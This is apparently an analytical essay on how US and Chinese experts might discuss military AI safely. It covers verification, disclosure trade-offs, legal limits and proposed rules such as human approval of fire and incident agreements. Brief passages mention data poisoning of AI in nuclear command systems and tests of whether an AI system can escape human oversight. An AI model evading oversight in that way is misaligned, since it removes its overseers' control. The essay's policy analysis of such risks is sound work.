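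In a reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl argues that AI has a "double-distinguishability problem". Software with military uses, such as a tool for cyberattacks, may sit on both civilian and military networks. Even with plainly military equipment, an observer can hardly tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that doesn't. Examining the code might reveal the difference, but it might also show an inspector how to deceive the system. Such inspections would expose more as AI spreads to almost every system.

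Nuclear inspectors could sometimes check whether a missile was banned without fully examining its design. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz, inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to explain how AI models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

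In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) proposes "filterability" as a design goal for AI monitoring. A filterable system would separate the finding about compliance from everything else it collected and let the inspected country check what the inspectors had kept. Daley acknowledges that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

Better technology could make agreement harder. A series of harmless-looking reports on how a laboratory uses its chips might reveal when it runs its experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better software. A country that expects this will share less, which leaves its rival with more doubts and more reason to demand access.

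Governments also make a political choice about how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

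Kahl concludes that governments should look for useful steps that do not require verification, such as exchanging testing procedures or giving notice of exercises. Expert dialogues are better suited to working on such steps than on a limit that would require access to code to verify.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

In some mathematical models of technology races, information that reassures a rival can make both countries less safe, contrary to the assumption behind the argument so far.

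In *Racing to the precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can take precautions, but these slow it down. The best-performing team always wins, and the fewer precautions it has taken, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster that harms everyone. Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

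A small example with two teams shows why. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. That level is also subtracted from its performance. A safe victory is worth 1 to a team, a safe victory by its rival is worth 0.5, and a disaster is worth 0.

The race is dangerous when both teams know it is close. Suppose they know that team A's capability is 0.05 higher than team B's. If A chose a safety level of 0.2, B could win by choosing a level just under 0.15. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.15 to B, compared with 0.1 if it let A win. A therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.1 to remove B's incentive to overtake, and the race ends in disaster 90 percent of the time. If both teams knew that A's lead was 0.5, A could take every precaution and B would still gain nothing by overtaking.

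Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that research involves luck, so the better team does not always win. In their model, the chance that A wins depends on both teams' performance, *a* and *b*, after subtracting the cost of their precautions:

Probability that A wins = eᵐᵃ ÷ (eᵐᵃ + eᵐᵇ)

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead in performance is. If A leads by 0.1, its chance of winning is about 52 percent when *m* is 1 and over 99 percent when *m* is 50.

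Emery-Xu and colleagues use this model to compare three cases, in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Moving from the second case to the third has two opposing effects. Some rivals discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and take fewer precautions. They find that the first effect is stronger except when the race is highly decisive.

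Better information about Germany's progress might have slowed the race for the atomic bomb. American leaders did not know how far the Germans had got, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the bomb had he known that they would fail.

Two related models suggest that the effect also depends on what rivals share. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind avoids a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivalry is only moderate. Information that helped it catch up could therefore lead it to adopt the technology sooner. In *The IAEA Solution*, however, the leader can sometimes reduce the risk by sharing discoveries in return for the other side's promise to avoid one kind of technology.

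These models fit a race to a single breakthrough better than they fit most military AI. If two navies use software to identify ships, for example, either can still improve its software after the other's enters service. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, also question the assumption that a developer acts as a single, consistent decision-maker. They conclude that the effect of disclosure on races is unclear and that ordinary national security is a firmer reason for caution. The models still give experts a reason to avoid comparing how advanced their countries' most powerful systems are, especially if both sides believe that a small lead would be decisive.

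### A test for sharing

A government or a participant can weigh a particular disclosure with a simple test. Share the information if:

Fall in accident risk × Loss avoided > Chance of exploitation × Advantage lost

Suppose country A is considering whether its experts should give country B a report on how A tests its missile-warning software. The full report includes the confidence level at which the software reports a missile and the weather in which it makes mistakes. An edited version leaves these out but still explains how engineers test the software, when they repeat the tests and who can take the software out of service. The numbers below are invented, and the losses are in arbitrary units.

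| | Full report | Edited report |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accident risk | 2 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
| Loss avoided | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Expected benefit** | **20** | **15** |
| Chance that B exploits the information | 30% | 5% |
| Advantage lost | 200 | 40 |
| **Expected cost** | **60** | **2** |
| Decision | Withhold | Share |

The risk of an accident might fall because B adopts some of the same tests, or because B's officers are slower to assume that a strange act by A's forces was deliberate. Removing the sensitive detail reduces the expected benefit by 5 and the expected harm by 58.

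Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the result depends on them. If the edited report lowered the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the benefit would be 1 and A should withhold it. The test is more useful for comparing two versions of a document than for proving that either is safe to share. An official may not know whether the benefit is 15 or 5 but still be confident that deleting one number would remove most of the danger.

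The test can also mislead if officials apply it to one item at a time. Five edited documents might each pass but together let B work out the confidence level that A removed. Daley's warning about stored data also applies, since B may be able to draw conclusions in five years that it cannot draw today.

Government incentives probably favour secrecy. An official who approves a harmful disclosure may lose their job, while nobody gets credit for an accident that sharing information prevented. Outside experts may share too much, because they want the dialogue to succeed and would not have to fight with a system weakened by the disclosure.

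### What experts can discuss

The same subject can be safe at one level of detail and dangerous at another.

| Subject | Experts can usually discuss | Experts should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Public doctrine and definitions | Rules of engagement, which tell a crew exactly when it may fire |
| Sensors | The general problem of poor light or bad weather | The range or conditions at which a particular sensor fails |
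| AI models | Types of failure described in published research | Inputs that fool a model now in service |
| Testing | The steps of a test, who approves the result and when to repeat it | Code, test data and scores |
| Deployment | An invented unit in an invented strait | Where and when real units use a system |
| Accidents | Past cases with published investigations | Faults that engineers have not yet fixed |

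Past accidents are especially useful because much of the harm from disclosing them has already happened. During the 2003 war, an enemy would have valued Britain's finding that the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Once the army had changed the criteria, the finding would have been less useful to an enemy, but engineers everywhere could still learn from the mistake.

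Rules of engagement are the hardest information to share, because a rival would most like to know when a crew, or its software, will open fire. A pilot who knew the exact distance at which a ship would shoot could stay outside it in peacetime, but could also fly just beyond it to harass the ship or prepare an attack. Experts can discuss what kinds of behaviour seem threatening without disclosing that distance.

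Kahl's proposal for testing works the same way. The United States and China would exchange their principles for testing AI in surveillance, command and weapons, and describe how they document the results, but would not exchange code. To prevent a false cyber alarm like the one in the earlier example, a shared procedure could have engineers test defensive systems against each software update before installing it. Neither country would have to reveal how its system recognises an intruder. The weakness is that a written procedure does not prove that anyone follows it.

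Participants can also reveal information through their choice of topics. Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, give the example of a company that has started testing its models for a particular dangerous ability. A listener may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the models are close to having it. Likewise, if one team keeps returning to cyberattacks, the other may suspect that the first team's country has made a breakthrough in them. Organisers could reduce this problem by agreeing on a broad list of risks in advance and having the teams discuss all of them.

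Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer a check on this sorting, although they study AI safety in general and not military systems. They ask whether working together would advance dangerous AI, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. They then apply these questions to four areas of research:

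- **Protocols**, such as agreed procedures and definitions, carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know.
- **Verification methods**, which check claims about an AI system, are also among the easier areas, although a partner might hide a flaw in a jointly built tool.
- **Shared infrastructure**, such as computers and research software, is harder because a partner could use it for other purposes.
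- **Evaluations**, which measure what a system can do, are harder because joint tests may require access to the system itself.

Their ranking supports sharing test procedures and definitions, including a common definition of an AI incident. But some test procedures could help a rival, because evaluators often look for ways to get the best possible performance out of a model. Telling a language model to "think step by step", for example, improved its results on many tasks. A military that shared such a technique would help its rival build a better system, even if it shared no code. Similarly, Guest and Williams would rather share tests for whether an AI system can escape human oversight than tests for whether it can help build a weapon, since a rival has less use for a system that nobody controls.

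The high rating for verification is compatible with Kahl's pessimism about inspecting military AI, because Bucknall and colleagues are rating research into verification methods. Scientists could develop a method on civilian computers or a dummy drone, and publish it so that others could look for hidden flaws, long before any government agreed to use it on real weapons. However, Bucknall and colleagues do not estimate the benefits of cooperation, so their ranking covers only the part of the test concerned with its drawbacks.

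The safe topics may also be the less important ones. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, Wang sees some agreement on basic principles for military AI but expects more fruitful talks on subjects such as crime, terrorism and the social effects of AI. A dialogue focused on those subjects would risk exposing fewer secrets but do less to prevent a crisis at sea. In another reply to Sisson, Xiao Qian suggests that both countries define the areas that are too sensitive for cooperation and then avoid continually expanding them. Otherwise, officials could keep adding difficult subjects until only general principles were left to discuss.

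### The precedent of nuclear locks

The United States has shared military safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which lock a nuclear weapon so that nobody can set it off without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, citing research by Jeffrey Ding, say this was possible because both countries could see the benefit of preventing an unauthorised explosion, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

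The case passes the sharing test easily. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so even a small reduction in that risk was very valuable. Knowing that American weapons had locks did not let Soviet forces open them. Some safeguards for military AI are similar. A country could explain that its drones stop and return when they lose contact with their operators, without revealing the signal that controls them. Even this would need care, because an enemy might then jam the drones' radios to send them home.

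The comparison is weaker for AI models themselves. A lock makes a nuclear weapon harder to misuse but no more destructive, while many techniques that make AI safer also make it more useful. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more answers like those rated highly. In a military system, safety and usefulness could overlap even more. Software that mistakes fewer fishing boats for warships endangers fewer fishermen and wastes fewer missiles. An American official might reasonably refuse to help China improve such software, even though better Chinese software could prevent an accident.

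The precedent therefore supports sharing safeguards around an AI system, such as a way to shut it down or a rule for approving updates, more than methods for improving its judgment. The example's age also limits the comparison, because early locks were simple, while fully explaining a modern AI safeguard might require disclosing many details about the system it protects.

### What the law allows

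Participants also have to stay within the law, which does not weigh risks in the same way as the test above.

The main American restriction on military contacts with China is Section 1201 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000, which became law in October 1999. It forbids the secretary of defense to authorise any contact between American forces and China's People's Liberation Army that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to certain subjects. These include nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, military space operations and experiments in joint warfare. The law exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian work. It does not mention AI, but armed forces use AI in most of the areas it lists.

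The statute covers the risk of disclosure and does not require the secretary to weigh it against the risk of an accident. The word "inappropriate" leaves some room for judgment, so the Pentagon can still hold talks on avoiding collisions, for example. Because the law governs contacts by the armed forces, it does not directly restrict scholars or retired officers in unofficial dialogues. A serving officer could find it harder to join semi-official talks.

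Export controls also apply to private citizens. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, which covers items such as encryption software. Under American rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it. Stricter rules cover technical information about weapons, and the United States generally refuses licences to send such information to China. The controls do not normally cover published information, so an engineer can discuss an open research paper but may need a licence to explain an unpublished way of protecting a drone from jamming.

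Chinese participants work under the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which covers defence, foreign affairs, and science and technology, among other fields. A revision that took effect in May 2024 also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. People who have handled secrets face restrictions for a period after leaving their posts, which can include limits on foreign travel. Because the law is so broad, a retired Chinese officer may not know whether an unpublished fact is safe to mention, and so has good reason to keep to public documents. Former American officials must protect classified information for life.

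Legal restrictions can themselves be disputed. An article in China-US Focus argues that official talks on AI tend to stall on sanctions and limits on technology, leaving less time for the risks both countries face. Experts can set this dispute aside more easily than officials because they have no power to lift sanctions.

### Do the talks serve intelligence gathering?

A dialogue can stay within the law and still help a rival's spies. Participants may accidentally reveal sensitive information over dinner, and an intelligence service can learn from their attendance who knows what, who needs money and who disagrees with the government. Guest and Williams do not cover this danger in their list of safe topics because it does not depend on the agenda. Choosing topics carefully therefore gives only partial protection.

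Supporters reply that both sides learn from talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who handled export controls at the embassy in Beijing, made this case for official talks in July 2026. Chu argued that talks show Americans where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed. She also asked whether the United States wanted to give up the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

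Chu's argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would also give a Chinese official who read it good reason to keep the best engineers at home. Chu also treats two kinds of knowledge as equally welcome. Both countries become safer if each learns that the other does not want a war and tests its weapons carefully. But if they learn how to blind each other's radars, each has more reason to fear an attack and perhaps to strike first. Equal gains in intelligence therefore do not prove that a dialogue has done any good.

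It is also hard to tell whether both sides gain equally. The United States publishes more about its military AI, so an American participant may have less to reveal that is new to China. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a more closed state has more to lose from the same amount of openness. The Americans would therefore gain more if Chinese participants spoke freely, but Chinese participants are often more guarded.

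A promise not to use the talks for spying would solve little. In 2015, the United States and China pledged not to steal trade secrets through cyberattacks "with the intent" of helping their own companies. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* observes that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. Organisers have more control over practical matters. They can keep serving engineers with access to current weapons out of the room, ask participants to clear unpublished material beforehand, and assume that both governments will receive a full account of what people say.

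Participants may also mislead each other, on purpose or through boasting. Guest and Williams warn that someone might hint at an impressive secret project, which the other side cannot check and may overestimate. They suggest that a meeting afterwards to review the talks could help participants notice when they have formed a distorted view. An engineer at such a meeting could ask whether the team heard any claims that went beyond what the rival had published, and whether there was evidence for them.

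## Rules of conduct that experts have proposed for armed forces

A rule of conduct limits what armed forces do with a weapon but lets them own it. Such rules are easier to agree on than limits on military AI itself because rivals can see much of the conduct without inspecting any software. Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine commander, sorted features of uncrewed ships and aircraft by how easily outsiders can check them in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Outsiders can usually check a craft's location, movement, lights, markings and broadcasts, and sometimes whether it is armed. But they cannot readily tell whether a person or a program is steering it, what it would do if attacked, how many others are nearby, or whether it carries a nuclear weapon.

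Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made a set of proposals in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American view by Melanie Sisson and a Chinese one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Colin Kahl's reply to Sisson contains the fullest list of proposals to come from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Some of its eight steps are preparation for rules, such as agreeing on a list of the ways AI can fail and on definitions of dangerous acts.

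### Human authorisation in routine encounters

American and Chinese warships often follow each other at sea, and fighters intercept the other side's patrol aircraft. Kahl proposes requiring a person to approve any use of weapons in these peacetime encounters, including weapons on AI-enabled platforms. The rule is meant to stop software from opening fire when it mistakes a close pass for an attack.

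Everyone nearby would see the shot, but only the side that fired would know whether a person had approved it. Sun Chenghao, another contributor to the same paper, argues that a state must be able to demonstrate human control, because in many systems the person gives only "formal approval or symbolic oversight". To demonstrate it, navies would probably have to disclose logs that they prefer to keep secret.

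The rule would also slow defensive fire. CNAS (2022) pointed out that nuclear command in both countries requires a human decision, but shipboard defence systems do not. A missile that flies at 700 metres a second and appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away will hit the ship in about 36 seconds, so a captain who had to approve each defensive shot might lose the ship.

A navy could avoid the delay by treating the order to switch on automatic mode as approval for every shot the system then fires. On that reading, the Patriot battery that destroyed an American Hornet fighter in 2003 would have complied with the rule, since an officer had ordered the launchers ready. The rule therefore has to specify whether an approval covers one target or a period of time. The two countries might allow automatic fire at incoming missiles and require approval for each shot at a ship or aircraft. This would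 not have protected the Hornet, because the computer had classified it as a missile.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest another rule for uncrewed craft, which a country could declare without waiting for an agreement. Its autonomous ships would fire back if fired upon, but would never fire first. If every country did the same, no autonomous ship would start a fight. The rule would let ships defend themselves quickly, but without the human approval that Kahl wants. It depends on software correctly recognising an attack. If one vessel wrongly detected a shot and fired, the vessel it hit would return fire under the same rule.

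Some Americans object that any such rule would bind the United States more than China. Horowitz and Scharre partly agree, since democracies often have internal procedures that make them keep their agreements. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), cite China's poor record on the 2015 cyber agreement as a reason for vigilance, but note that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats could promote responsible behaviour without constraining American capabilities. Kahl's rule would still constrain the United States somewhat, because it requires human approval for every use of weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as Qi Haotian describes it in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, has a looser requirement, that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

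### Notice of exercises with drone swarms

Kahl wants both countries to give advance notice of AI-enabled exercises in peacetime, including those with drone swarms, and to share safety lessons afterwards. Several hundred drones taking off together near Taiwan could look like the start of an attack, and advance notice would give the other side's analysts another explanation to consider.

A breach would be fairly easy to detect, because a country that sees a large swarm can check whether it received a notice. The term "AI-enabled" is harder to apply, because outside observers can't easily tell whether a craft uses AI. The rule would be clearer if it applied to every large exercise with uncrewed craft, whatever software they ran. Shugart warns that small drones are easy to hide, so a notice would be easier to check if it gave the area and dates of the exercise instead of the number of drones.

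The main drawback of announcing exercises is that an attacker can use the announcement as cover. Russia said that some of the forces it gathered around Ukraine in early 2022 were taking part in exercises, and then invaded. A rival can also use the notice to time the arrival of its surveillance ships. Sun would go further than Kahl and have states give advance notice of deployments and report on operations afterwards. This would be riskier for them, because a deployed unit may have to fight and an enemy could use the information against it.

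### Nuclear command and cyberattacks on infrastructure

The experts agree that AI makes attacks on nuclear command systems (NC3) more dangerous, but they propose different rules. Kahl proposes that neither country use AI to interfere with the other's NC3. In the May 2026 brief *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang proposes that neither country use cyberattacks or data poisoning against the AI systems inside the other's NC3.

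The September papers address which decisions humans should make. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson wants humans to keep sole authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack NC3, and protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

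The wording matters, as four hypothetical acts show.

| Would the rule forbid it? | Kahl | Jiang, May 2026 | Sisson, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program attacks an early-warning radar without an order | Yes | Only if it attacks an AI system there | Yes |
| An officer orders an AI-enabled attack on the same radar | Yes | Only if it attacks an AI system there | No |
| Hackers who use no AI poison the data behind a missile-warning model | No | Yes | No |
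| A program shuts down a strategically important power grid without an order | No, unless this disrupts NC3 | No, unless this disrupts AI in NC3 | Yes |

Sisson and Jiang differ mainly over infrastructure. Sisson's rule lets commanders attack any target that other laws allow, as long as a person gives the order. Jiang would also protect certain targets. If that protection covered attacks ordered by people, a country whose hospitals lost power would only need to find out who was responsible to know whether the rule had been broken. Under Sisson's rule, it would also need to find out whether a person had given the order, which is almost impossible to do from outside.

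Sisson's rule would restrict a military less, since it would give up some automation but none of its options. However, if both countries trusted each other to keep the rule, the victim of a malfunction would have more reason to think that someone had ordered the attack.

Protecting whole categories of targets would require greater concessions. As a gentler start, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests that the two governments identify protected kinds of infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Xiao proposes this mainly to prevent misuse by non-state actors, where cooperation looks most promising. Agreeing that criminals must not attack hospitals is easier than promising not to attack them in a war, but both governments could later apply the list to their own forces.

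None of these rules would clearly have prevented the false alarm in the earlier example, in which country A's defensive software flooded a server without knowing that it carried country B's radar data. A's programmers could have set the software to avoid NC3 and still not known that this server was part of it. Jiang recognises that NC3 networks are hard to identify because they are widely spread and include many civilian and dual-use parts, and wants the two countries to explore how to tell which ones to avoid. But A could also use a list of computers it must not attack to choose targets in a war. A could do without a list by requiring human approval before its defensive software acted on any foreign network. Its defences would be slower, and the approving officer might not know what the server did either, but would at least have time to ask about the software update that set off the alarm.

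If the United States accepted a broad ban on interfering with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), it would have to give up part of its military strategy. Jiang points to its "left-of-launch" strategy, which aims to disable enemy missiles before launch, partly through cyber and electronic attacks on the systems that command them. Kahl's version would restrict such attacks only if they used AI, though most cyber operations may soon do so. Jiang accepts that the proposals in the May brief fall far short of "credible and verifiable assurances".

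Jiang, Shugart, and Horowitz and Scharre also propose keeping nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms. Horowitz and Scharre apply this to craft that can return, such as bombers and submarines, but not to missiles, which have never had crews. A crew can physically prevent a launch if software fails or a hacker takes over. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed a nuclear-armed uncrewed craft, so most states would be giving up only a future option. But Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed undersea drone, and some states may think such craft would help them strike back after an attack.

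Jiang would introduce the ban in stages, starting with disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then bringing in other countries, and eventually negotiating a treaty. Compliance would be difficult to check because an outsider cannot easily see whether a drone carries a nuclear weapon. One expert also told Shugart that a pledge might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether particular ships or aircraft carry nuclear weapons.

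### A shared meaning for "meaningful human control"

Several of these rules rely on the idea of human control, which the American and Chinese glossaries define differently. Jiang's September paper calls for a shared definition, so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a workshop whose participants noted a similar problem among the five main nuclear powers. Four had said that humans should control nuclear decisions, but there was no agreement on what this meant in practice. The participants also knew of no process for assessing proposals to add AI to NC3.

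The disagreement may be about the purpose of human control as well as how many seconds an officer has to decide. According to the Arms Control Association, having a human "in the loop" of nuclear decisions has historically meant that a person verifies and analyses the information from the warning systems. In the May brief, Jiang instead describes the principle's aim as stopping "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions, and so securing the national leadership's absolute control. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, a study of the debate inside China, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) also identify control led by the Communist Party as one of the debate's defining principles.

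Both countries want people to check warnings and leaders to authorise launches, but the two aims can conflict. For example, an officer who distrusts a computer's warning might delay passing on a launch order. The officer is exercising human control if the term means that people examine the evidence, but undermining it if the term means that only the leadership decides. A definition of human control would have to specify which people should have it.

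China may not want to define human control precisely. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson find that Chinese actors use ambiguity strategically, to balance international cooperation against national security. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also flexible. Sun Chenghao, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, proposes breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identifying the risks of each, and looking for red lines that both countries can accept. Experts could, for example, list the decisions to declare a warning genuine, raise the alert level, move launchers and fire. For each decision, they could write down who must make it, what that person must know and how much time that person needs. Defining human control this way would leave governments less freedom to reinterpret their promises.

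### An agreement on incidents between autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" to govern how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near those of other countries. The agreement could also include notice of deployments in disputed areas and talks between militaries about any problems. Founders Pledge later gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* recounts that one participant in a CNAS workshop thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all previous years combined.

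Horowitz and Scharre draw on prize law, which developed from the 12th century and regulated how warships and privateers could stop and seize other ships in wartime. Captains were often out of reach of their superiors, so they needed rules for acting on their own, as software does now. Horowitz and Scharre think the best rules are those that hurt whoever breaks them. An army that kills soldiers who surrender gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. Rules without this quality can collapse. In the First World War, submarines that surfaced to follow prize law exposed themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

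By this standard, one item on Kahl's list looks promising. Both countries would pledge not to use AI to fake or manipulate official communications with each other, and would agree on ways to verify a text or voice. A government that faked a call from the other side's admiral would damage a channel it might need the next day, and the verification procedure would make the fake less likely to succeed.

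Horowitz and Scharre's proposal to mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals meets the standard less well. A country could gain by labelling a remotely piloted boat "autonomous" to make others keep their distance, and nobody could check the label. Honest markings could also mislead others, which may be more dangerous than having no markings. Many systems switch between modes, and even their own operators have misunderstood them.

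Experts also suggest keeping autonomous systems out of agreed areas, and breaches would often be visible. But encounters are most likely to escalate in areas that more than one country claims, and a government may fear that keeping its systems out would weaken its claim.

Shugart turned the general idea into draft rules. The United States would first declare its own rules, then seek small changes to its existing agreements with China, and finally negotiate a fuller set. The fuller set would provide radio frequencies on which crewed ships could contact uncrewed ones, and would forbid blinding an uncrewed craft's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors. Either country could suspend everything except the nuclear rule at any time. That right makes the rules easier to accept, and using it would warn the other side, but it also lets a country suspend the rules when they matter most.

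Shugart and Jacquelyn Schneider, who also wrote scenarios for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, had experts test the options in a tabletop exercise set six years in the future, Breaking Defense reported. Scenario exercises suggest that such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis, according to War on the Rocks. One reason is that leaders may want to keep their freedom of action with drones. Shooting one down lets a government respond forcefully without killing anyone, which Shugart calls a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. He still expects the rules to help in ordinary times by making a crisis less likely.

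### How the 1972 agreement worked

The model for most of these ideas is the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. In the 1960s, ships of the two navies shadowed each other at close range and their aircraft flew low over each other's decks. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in May 1967. The two governments signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It limited no weapons and did not restrict where either navy could sail on the high seas. Its main rules were these:

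- Ships had to follow the international rules for preventing collisions and stay well clear of each other. A ship that was watching another could not endanger it or get in its way.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots could not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
- Ships in sight of each other had to signal their operations and intentions with flags, lights or sounds, using international codes or other signals that the two navies agreed on.
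- Each side had to broadcast a warning, as a rule three to five days ahead, before doing anything at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft.

After a collision or other incident, the two navies exchanged information through the naval attachés at their embassies. Delegations led by naval officers met every year to review how the agreement was working. The officers knew what a dangerous turn looked like, and because they met in private, an admiral could listen to a complaint without having to defend the country's honour in public. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

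The agreement also left out issues that the navies could not agree on or would not discuss. It set no minimum distance between ships and did not regulate submerged submarines, whose movements both countries kept secret.

Shugart finds that the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. Relations between the two countries were also improving in the early 1970s, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. The ships were in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own, whereas the agreement covered the high seas. The agreement was better at preventing accidents than at restraining a government that wanted to send a deliberate signal.

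### The weaker record between the United States and China

The US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 created regular meetings on safety at sea but set no detailed rules of conduct. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days.

In April 2014, more than 20 navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Like the 1972 agreement, it advises captains not to aim weapons at other ships, and it supplies radio procedures and standard signals. The code is voluntary and does not cover the coastguard and militia vessels that China often uses in disputed waters. That November, the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum that drew on the code and set rules for encounters between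 their ships. They added rules for aircraft the following year.

Horowitz and Scharre, and separately Shugart, note that dangerous encounters continued. In 2018, a Chinese destroyer came within about 40 metres of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea. In October 2023, the Pentagon reported that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China blames such encounters on American patrols near its coast.

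That dispute helps explain why similar rules had weaker results. The American and Soviet navies met in many seas, and each wanted protection from the other's captains. Most US–China encounters take place close to China, often in areas that China claims and the United States considers international. A rule that made these encounters safer would also make it easier for the United States to continue its patrols, which China wants to end. Shugart adds that Beijing seems to treat military contacts as a reward for good behaviour, while Washington sees them as most useful when relations are bad. China cancelled the maritime consultations in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

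A rule can still have some effect when states break it. Agreements between India and China to limit weapons along their disputed border did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. Shugart thinks the agreements may have limited the number of deaths. He also warns that a government may use the other side's violation of a rule to justify escalating.

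### What carries over to uncrewed systems

Rules about movement carry over best to drones. A drone boat can stay out of a formation's path, and a drone aircraft can avoid diving at a ship. A rival can see whether they do so without inspecting their code, which Horowitz and Scharre consider the main advantage of rules of the road.

Other rules were written for crewed vessels. Breaking Defense explains that existing agreements either require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting lookouts around the clock, or do not cover such vessels. The 1972 signals were meant for sailors with binoculars, so an uncrewed vessel would need software to recognise a flag in fog or understand a radio call in accented English, and it might miss a warning that any officer would understand.

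Digital broadcasts are easier for machines to read. Merchant ships already transmit their identity, position and course automatically, and Shugart notes that others can check this data against their own sensors to catch a false position. Sensors cannot confirm a statement about intentions. Shugart also wants uncrewed craft to be able to signal that their operators have lost control. At night, ships have long shown two red lights, one above the other, to signal that they cannot manoeuvre as the rules require. On a drone, the system that showed the lights would have to keep working after the rest had failed.

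Vague rules are also harder for a machine to follow. An experienced captain knows roughly what "well clear" means in a particular sea, but a programmer may have to turn it into a number. If country A programs its boats to stay 500 metres away and country B's boats treat anything within 1,000 metres as a threat, both can follow the rule as they understand it and still have a dangerous encounter. Agreeing on a number would solve this, but it would carry the same risk as disclosing a ship's firing distance. Shugart warns that a navy may also provoke a rival's uncrewed craft to learn how they react.

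Good behaviour in the past is weaker evidence when software is in charge. Suppose that a navy watches a rival's drone boats in 300 encounters and sees no breach. If the boats broke the rules 1 percent of the time, and the encounters were independent, the chance of such a clean record would be

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so the navy could be fairly confident that the true rate was lower. But this applies only to the conditions it observed. It says little about what the boats would do under attack, and an overnight software update could make all 300 observations out of date. A crew's habits usually change more slowly.

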